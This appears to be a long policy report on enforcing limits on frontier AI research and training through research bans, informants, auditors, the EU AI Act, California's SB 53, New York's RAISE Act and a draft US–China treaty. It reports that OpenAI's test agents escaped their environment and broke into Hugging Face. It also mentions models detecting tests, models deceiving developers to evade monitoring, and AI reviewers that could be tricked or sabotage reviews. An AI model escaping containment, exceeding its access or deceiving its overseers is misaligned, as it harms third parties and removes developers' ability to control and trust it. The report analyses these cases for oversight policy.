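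Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method works at scale, so these innovations took more compute than he estimated. On the other hand, researchers who had little compute would use it more carefully. He also found that the FLOP used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Chip controls would then block more research each year, unless the growth only reflects how much compute researchers had.

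*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives another reason to expect more from chip controls. It attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations that help large training runs most. These are the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers with only a small cluster might overlook such methods because their benefit looks modest at that scale.

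Barnett's data qualify this argument. The original transformer experiments took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in a little over a day at 40 per cent of peak speed. The experiments that established the better balance took about 10^23 FLOP and would occupy 16 H100s for more than six months. A small hidden cluster could be enough to find an important idea, but not to learn how much it would help in a large run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that recent algorithms may favour large runs only because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited large runs.

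### What a ban would cover

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would divide this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also break the treaty. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. The ban could extend to approaches other than today's deep learning, since one of them might need so little hardware that chip controls would be useless against it.

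In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with such a ban, whatever its exact scope. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established AI company, and academics with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Someone has to talk, or investigators have to know where to look |
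| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | No reach beyond known organisations |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, screening of what models are asked to do | No reach to hidden chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping AI that can do AI research, and secret algorithms, out of more hands | No way to recall what has already spread |

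Scher ranked the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their costs and benefits. Five of the 28 mechanisms discourage or prevent violations rather than detect them. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because half of Barnett's innovations needed only a small cluster, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### Informants and interviews

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the mechanisms against covert projects, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the team's recent papers calls protecting them an easy step that requires no new technology. Scher models rewards on the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The programme pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation. It has paid out more than $2 billion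 since 2010.

The draft treaty would protect informants but not pay them. It would forbid retaliation, void confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and require members to offer informants and their families asylum or similar protection. Scher and colleagues note that rewards could be added, but that governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country. One precedent for asylum is a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

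The securities programme suits violations by companies, because a regulator can fine a company and share the money with the informant. A government running a covert project pays no fines, so other governments would have to fund the reward, and the informant would risk prison or worse. Scher and colleagues hope that people inside such a project would come forward because they feared superintelligence themselves. Some might, but a government would presumably recruit people who didn't share that fear. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people for years before a senior insider defected.

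Inspectors could also question researchers who used to do restricted work or now work in related fields. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. That would also make it dangerous for the researcher to reveal anything the government wanted to hide. Scher suggests adding lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

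The treaty would let governments track where these researchers work. Governments took a gentler approach with Soviet weapons scientists in 1994, when they founded the International Science and Technology Center to keep them employed in peaceful research. A similar programme could employ AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban, which would give them a reason to refuse illegal work.

### Auditors, code reviews and approved methods

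Companies that could easily do forbidden research would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. For example, OpenAI could still build products with its existing models under a halt, but the United States and China would place a few full-time auditors inside the company to confirm that it was doing nothing more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, usually two per plant.

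This precedent shows that private companies can operate with government inspectors permanently on site, but AI auditors would have a harder job. Nuclear inspectors work for the plant's own government and check whether it runs safely. An AI auditor might work for a rival government, would be surrounded by valuable trade secrets, and would have to recognise a forbidden idea in a few lines of code.

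Scher would have an AI system do most of the reading. It would screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether something broke the rules. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need evidence that all the code went through the review, and they would have to trust that nobody could trick the AI and that it would not sabotage the review.

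A list of approved training techniques would simplify the review. The MIRI team proposes that anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips submit all the code, and that inspectors, probably using software, check it against the list. The list would initially include every major known method. An unfamiliar technique would then be evidence that someone had done restricted research, even if they had done it in secret. Inspectors would only have to decide whether the technique was new and relevant to advanced AI, not how dangerous it was.

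The list would not affect training on hidden chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, but a hidden site with 10,000 would need only 42 minutes. The list would therefore mainly hinder small projects that had to borrow a large, monitored cluster to test whether their ideas worked at scale.

Inspectors could also test the models that companies offer. If a treaty froze both compute and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would suggest a violation. Scher cautions that a test result could justify only further investigation, because researchers can't reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

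### How many people matter

Monitoring people is practical only if there are few enough of them. For its estimate of 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, the MIRI team added up the published contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The total was 2,708 people, which the team roughly doubled to allow for companies that don't publish such lists. The smaller estimate, that only hundreds are critical, has weaker support. Scher and colleagues describe it as a common belief and cite an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for general AI, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for everyone whose work is relevant.

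The cost of a monitoring agency depends on how many researchers it has to monitor. Suppose inspectors interviewed each researcher four times a year, and one interviewer could manage 200 interviews a year. Monitoring 500 researchers would take ten interviewers, and monitoring 50,000 would take a thousand. Governments that feared extinction could afford even the larger agency, but it would question many people who had never worked on anything dangerous.

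A member of the MIRI team guessed that without the top 500 researchers, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. If algorithms now cut the compute needed for a capability threefold a year, the same cut would then take three years. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need only 10^24 FLOP after about six years instead of two. He called this an uncertain gut estimate, and it assumes that nobody would replace the top researchers.

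Scher expects that making the research a crime would do even more. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The figure also doesn't apply where a government secretly pays researchers to continue, since those researchers would have little reason to fear their own police.

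### When AI does the research

These estimates assume that people do the research, but companies are handing more of it to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

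OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

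Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, when it published a safety report on its model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

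The independent evaluator METR found a larger effect at Anthropic, where capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's own research probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the public version leaves out the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

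People still supply most of the important ideas, so monitoring them would slow a covert project. But with coding agents, such a project may need fewer people. OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent. A smaller staff means fewer potential informants and fewer people for inspectors to interview. Scher writes that once AI can do nearly all the work, a secret project will need only compute. Agents are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers.

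Automation also helps enforcers in one way, because governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than they could decently monitor people. Scher suggests screening everything that models read and write on declared chips for signs of forbidden research, or allowing those chips to run only approved models. Both measures would have to cover nearly all suitable chips, because a model can run on just a few. The closest precedent for the second measure is copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record.

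It would be safer never to build models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that caps computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and such a rule comes too late for today's models. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because in August 2025 these did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. OpenAI's figures make that assumption doubtful, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that if models could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

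How much this weakens enforcement depends on whether compute or labour now limits research. If ideas are plentiful and experiments need many chips, cheap AI research agents would mostly wait for hardware, and chip controls would still slow them. If a few chips are enough to run the agents and test their ideas, a developer could make progress with even a small hidden cluster. Scher notes that no public evidence settles the question.

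### Objections to restricting research

Nobody has yet defined the research that a ban would prohibit. The MIRI team admits that it has no good, specific definition, and Scher's study of verification deliberately leaves the question open. Barnett's list shows why such research is hard to define. DeepSeek-V3 uses a technique for programming graphics processors that academics published in 2014, three years before the transformer. It also divides text into tokens with a method from a paper on translating rare words. A ban that exempts research on particular applications would probably have allowed that paper, and a ban broad enough to stop it would have covered much of computer science.

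Defenders reply that an expert body could define which research is banned and update the definition as the field changes, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. Researchers could register their plans in advance to avoid breaking the rules by accident. These are procedures for reaching a definition, but the proposals don't show that experts from rival governments would agree on one. The list of approved techniques is more concrete, but it applies only to larger training runs and doesn't specify which experiments are legal.

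A ban on publishing and teaching would also restrict academic freedom. Barnett classifies seven of his 36 innovations as academic work, so universities could not expect an exemption. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has no connection to the government. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have brought the question before the Supreme Court. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it as the only way to stop algorithms from undoing the chip controls. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous genetic experiments. The biologists' guidelines were voluntary, however, while the treaty would require governments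 to punish violations.

Some of the proposed monitoring is highly intrusive. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and secure offices where phones are banned. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. As safeguards, he and his colleagues propose narrow legal powers, international control and software that involves a human only when it finds a problem, but they have not worked out how these safeguards would restrain a government determined to abuse the tools. They also argue that an unrestricted race is worse for freedom because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, though this will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off.

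A ban could also hold back research on making AI safe. For example, training a model on human feedback helps to control its behaviour, but Barnett counts it among the sources of algorithmic progress. Some researchers also hope that more capable AI will solve the alignment problem for them, but a halt would prevent this. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind might be unable to solve it or might not be trustworthy, and that a halt would give people time to work on it. This is a substantial argument against relying on automated safety research, but they only outline it, and they do not explain how a regulator would treat a safety method that also made models more capable.

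Stopping research would also leave governments less able to judge what a covert project might have achieved. The MIRI team has considered a closely supervised "shadow" project, which would use as many chips as the authorities thought a violator had to estimate how far the violator could have got. This would mean deliberately doing the research that the treaty is meant to prevent. The team takes no firm position and leaves the decision to the treaty's negotiators.

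## Enforcing rules against companies under national law

Evidence from auditors, chip registries and informants affects a company only when an official with legal powers acts on it. Governments already have officials who can fine a company, take it to court, shut its data centres and, for crimes, have its executives imprisoned. The European Union and California impose duties on developers of the largest models but don't ban the models, so nobody has yet used these powers to stop a training run for being too large. But experience with those duties gives some idea of how well a stricter rule would work.

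### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has the most complete system for imposing duties on AI companies and penalizing those that break them. Its AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. All these developers must document their models. *Article 55* also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

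The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how a case can escalate:

1. The office demands documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office evaluates the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
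3. It can require the developer to correct a violation or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, including giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The developer can respond to the preliminary findings before the Commission decides. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

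The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models released before then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office could not compel anyone to comply until a year later, on 2 August 2026, and it still prefers to begin with informal talks.

It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the 29th. Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal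 talks. Some of these companies may have had only older models, but the number suggests that many developers ignore a duty while nobody can punish them for it.

By early December 2026, no fine against a developer of general-purpose models was publicly known, which is unsurprising after four months. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. A developer with enough chips could complete several forbidden training runs in a year.

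### American states, Washington and Beijing

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, lets companies write many of their own rules. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

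These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and must do so in court.

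New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates a supervisory office that can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers that are privately held must tell this office who owns 5 per cent or more of the company. Illinois went further in 2026 with the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

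| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can impose or seek a penalty | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
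| Fines known by early December 2026 | None | None | Not yet in force |

Federal law still does not require incident reports, but two bills would. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require reports within 72 hours and regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover models that have shown, unprompted, that they can greatly speed up AI research. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that both bills have stalled in Congress.

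The White House has tried to weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but some agencies have too little technical expertise. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently began to require security tests, ways to trace models, and protection against loss of control. Officials have also visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But several ministries share supervision, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's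 models. China could probably stop a company's training run faster than the United States could, if its officials recognised the violation.

### How much a fine hurts

The maximum fines differ widely. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which implies a turnover above €300 billion. That fine would equal about 11 days of Alphabet's revenue. California can demand at most $1 million for one violation, which Alphabet takes in in less than two minutes.

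A company deciding whether to break the law would also consider its chances of getting away with it:

expected fine = chance of being caught and fined × amount of the fine.

If enforcers caught and fined a third of violators, roughly the detection rate that Epoch AI cites for corporate fraud, the expected EU fine would be at most 1 per cent of turnover, or about €3 billion for Alphabet. Under California's SB 53, the expected fine would be about $333,000 per violation, while the chips needed to reach the law's compute threshold in 90 days cost about $1 billion.

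Legislators chose these low amounts. The California State Assembly recorded that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million.

Both systems are also lenient towards new companies with a lot of capital but few sales. A start-up that had bought $1 billion of chips but earned almost nothing last year would face an EU fine of at most €15 million, or 1.5 per cent of its chip spending if a euro were worth a dollar. In California it would pay nothing, because SB 53's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but sets no fine for those that don't.

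Fines deter a company least when it expects an enormous gain. If its executives believe that superintelligence would put them permanently ahead of everyone else, losing a percentage of last year's turnover won't change their minds. An order to stop using the model would take away part of that gain. The AI Office can get a model off the European market, but the developer can still use it elsewhere.

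### A break-in that California's AI law missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint against OpenAI described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were necessarily cyberattacks.

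SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The reason is the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
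- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion, so only the last category could apply. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. The definition has another gap that matters for rogue development, because a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody gets hurt, even though the thief could then skip the training run.

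The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that watches its models less closely will have less to report. OpenAI admitted after the break-in that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). New York's 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes warning signs harder to ignore but doesn't require the company to look for them. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

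European law has a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the European Union's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model with systemic risk does count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for internal work. But a company could train a dangerous model and experiment with it for months before then, so a ban on dangerous training would have to apply from the start of the training run.

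### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that long predate AI agents. His first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems. His second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. No court has ruled on either claim.

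OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it is also a good argument for a rule that covers the whole industry.

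The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $200,000 each. If it instead counted every person who had relied on a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and is asking for an injunction ordering it to change its practices. The injunction could have the greatest effect, because disobeying it would be contempt of court, which judges can punish with further fines or prison.

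Other authorities are using general laws in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic and has subpoenaed both, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

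General laws can cover conduct that SB 53 does not, but authorities can enforce them only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, and California sued 118 days later. Bonta's office also had to rely on what OpenAI disclosed, and the office accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation.

Regulators with better powers still need staff who can use them. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission has started to add staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The US agency's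 budget would buy fewer than 500 H100 chips at $31,000 each.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents mainly with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The accord describes four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

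The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can make a company accept security conditions before a foreign investment goes ahead, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former committee official applies that standard to the pact. He points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" set up the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, he writes, because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work on standards.

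The accord sets no deadlines for reporting incidents and doesn't require companies to tell a regulator about them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies choose the auditor, and there are no consequences if the board ignores a problem the auditor finds.

A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a company falsely tells the public that it has certain safeguards, a state can sue it for deception, as California has done. The accord's vague wording makes such a case harder to bring. The accord may be more useful as a draft of future law, because its signatories accept that legislation might eventually make sense. It would be awkward for them to oppose rules they have endorsed in principle.

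### Stronger options

Requiring a licence for training would let a regulator act before damage is done. A developer planning a run above the threshold would have to describe its hardware, methods and safeguards and wait for permission. Licensing would also make violations easier to prove, because prosecutors would only have to show that a company had crossed the threshold without a licence. They would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, which is much harder.

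The Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, but decided against it. The executive order of 2 June 2026 states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes.

Customer checks by cloud providers would help regulators find companies that train without a licence on rented chips. The new American export rule already makes some data centres find out who owns their customers, and a national law could extend this to every large customer. A provider can notice a large run without reading anyone's data, because it charges for chip time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and a law could require a report well before a customer reached that total. But regulators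 would have to combine the records of different providers, since one customer may use several. The checks would also miss companies that own their chips, including some of the largest developers.

Mandatory audits would let regulators see inside those companies, but their value depends heavily on who picks the auditor. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, so that an auditor can report bad news without losing a client. However, few people are available to do the work, and Christoph considers independent evaluators for frontier models even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff.

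Personal liability would address the weakness of fines, which mostly cost shareholders money. Executives would have much more to lose if they had to certify that their company had run no unlicensed training and could go to prison for lying. The penalties in SB 53 apply to the developer. Florida has tried to hold an individual liable under general law by suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with the company over alleged harm from ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Personal liability might lead executives to avoid learning about problems so that they can deny knowing about them. A law could counter this by requiring them to run specified checks before they certify.

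The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would be almost useless, because it might be impossible to prove a violation until the system existed. Banning precursors as well avoids this problem, but the list of precursors might be too broad. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) argues that the bill would make existing systems illegal. The bill's supporters might answer that a pause has to begin with systems close to today's, but they would need to persuade Congress to restrict products that many people already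 use.

### Cost, concentrated power and moving abroad

All these measures would cost developers money, though usually little compared with what they spend on hardware. Suppose a company owned chips that cost $1 billion and had a useful life of five years. A $10 million audit would add 1 per cent to the cost of the chips. If the chips stood idle for 30 days while a regulator considered an application, the company would lose about $16 million of their value. For a company in a close race, losing a month to a competitor would probably do far more harm than losing either sum. A regulator could reduce the delay by setting itself a deadline, but with a small staff it might then approve applications it hadn't understood.

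Concentration of power is a more serious objection. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments, so strict rules might protect them from new competitors. A government could also abuse its control over licences to reward friendly companies. Fist and colleagues are open to preparing limits on automated AI research, but they do not want to create a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. They support laws on incident reporting and risk management, and oppose any legal duty to publish the science behind AI progress.

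Supporters of licensing can reply that the rules need not apply to most companies. The chips for a 90-day run at 10^25 FLOP cost about $100 million, which already excludes nearly everyone. Published criteria and a right to appeal to the courts would also make it harder, though not impossible, to favour particular companies. This reply is weaker at the much lower limits in some treaty proposals, because universities and small firms would need licences too. Exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does from its penalties, is a poor way to protect them, because a well-funded start-up can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything. An exemption based on the size of the training run would fit the risk better.

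Finally, a company might move to avoid a rule. It can easily leave one American state for another, although New York's law covers models that operate there as well as those developed there. A single federal law would prevent companies from escaping rules this way, and the differing state rules are a reason to pass one, even for people who want light regulation. A developer can also stay out of the European market. It would lose its European customers, but the AI Act would not apply to models it trained elsewhere.

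Leaving the United States altogether would be much harder. A developer that wanted to train at SB 53's threshold abroad would need 32,500 H100s, about 33 megawatts of power and staff willing to emigrate. It would also need a country willing to host it, and the US government could refuse to license the export of the chips. These obstacles would shrink as algorithms improved. A company that stayed in the United States could also still move its most sensitive work to a foreign subsidiary. A national law could forbid this by covering everything the country's companies control, at home or abroad, but it would be difficult to enforce if the host country refused to let investigators in.

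## Acting against states that break or refuse an agreement

Only other states can act against a state that breaks or refuses an agreement, because no government has authority over it as one does over a company. They can inspect it, impose sanctions on it, sabotage its projects or attack it, but any of these measures can fail or start a wider conflict. The most detailed plan for using such measures is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

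### How the draft treaty would work

The draft agreement would bar members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction do so. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft also bans steps that might lead to superintelligence, including training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research into better training methods. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove intent.

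The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would keep records, propose technical rules and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. It would share everything it learned with both governments, which would also keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence agencies. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the Agency and the United States.

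Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, move it into a declared facility and register it. The register would list locations, chip types and, where available, serial numbers, and members would update it at least every 90 days. They would also announce transfers of AI chips 14 days ahead. Owners would keep their chips, though a university might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely. Concentrating chips in fewer places makes them easier to inspect, and to disable if a member breaks the agreement.

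A dispute between members would normally escalate like this:

1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The Executive Council can approve a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
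4. Members can restrict trade and assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, members can sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its AI infrastructure by military force.

In an emergency, a member could go straight to the last step if it had credible evidence of a violation. Its response would have to be proportionate, and it would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

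The explanation and inspection could take six days, not counting the council's deliberations, while 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three. This delay is less serious than it sounds, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous with current algorithms. A project aiming at superintelligence would presumably have to run for much longer. But better algorithms would shrink the margin between the limit and the dangerous level.

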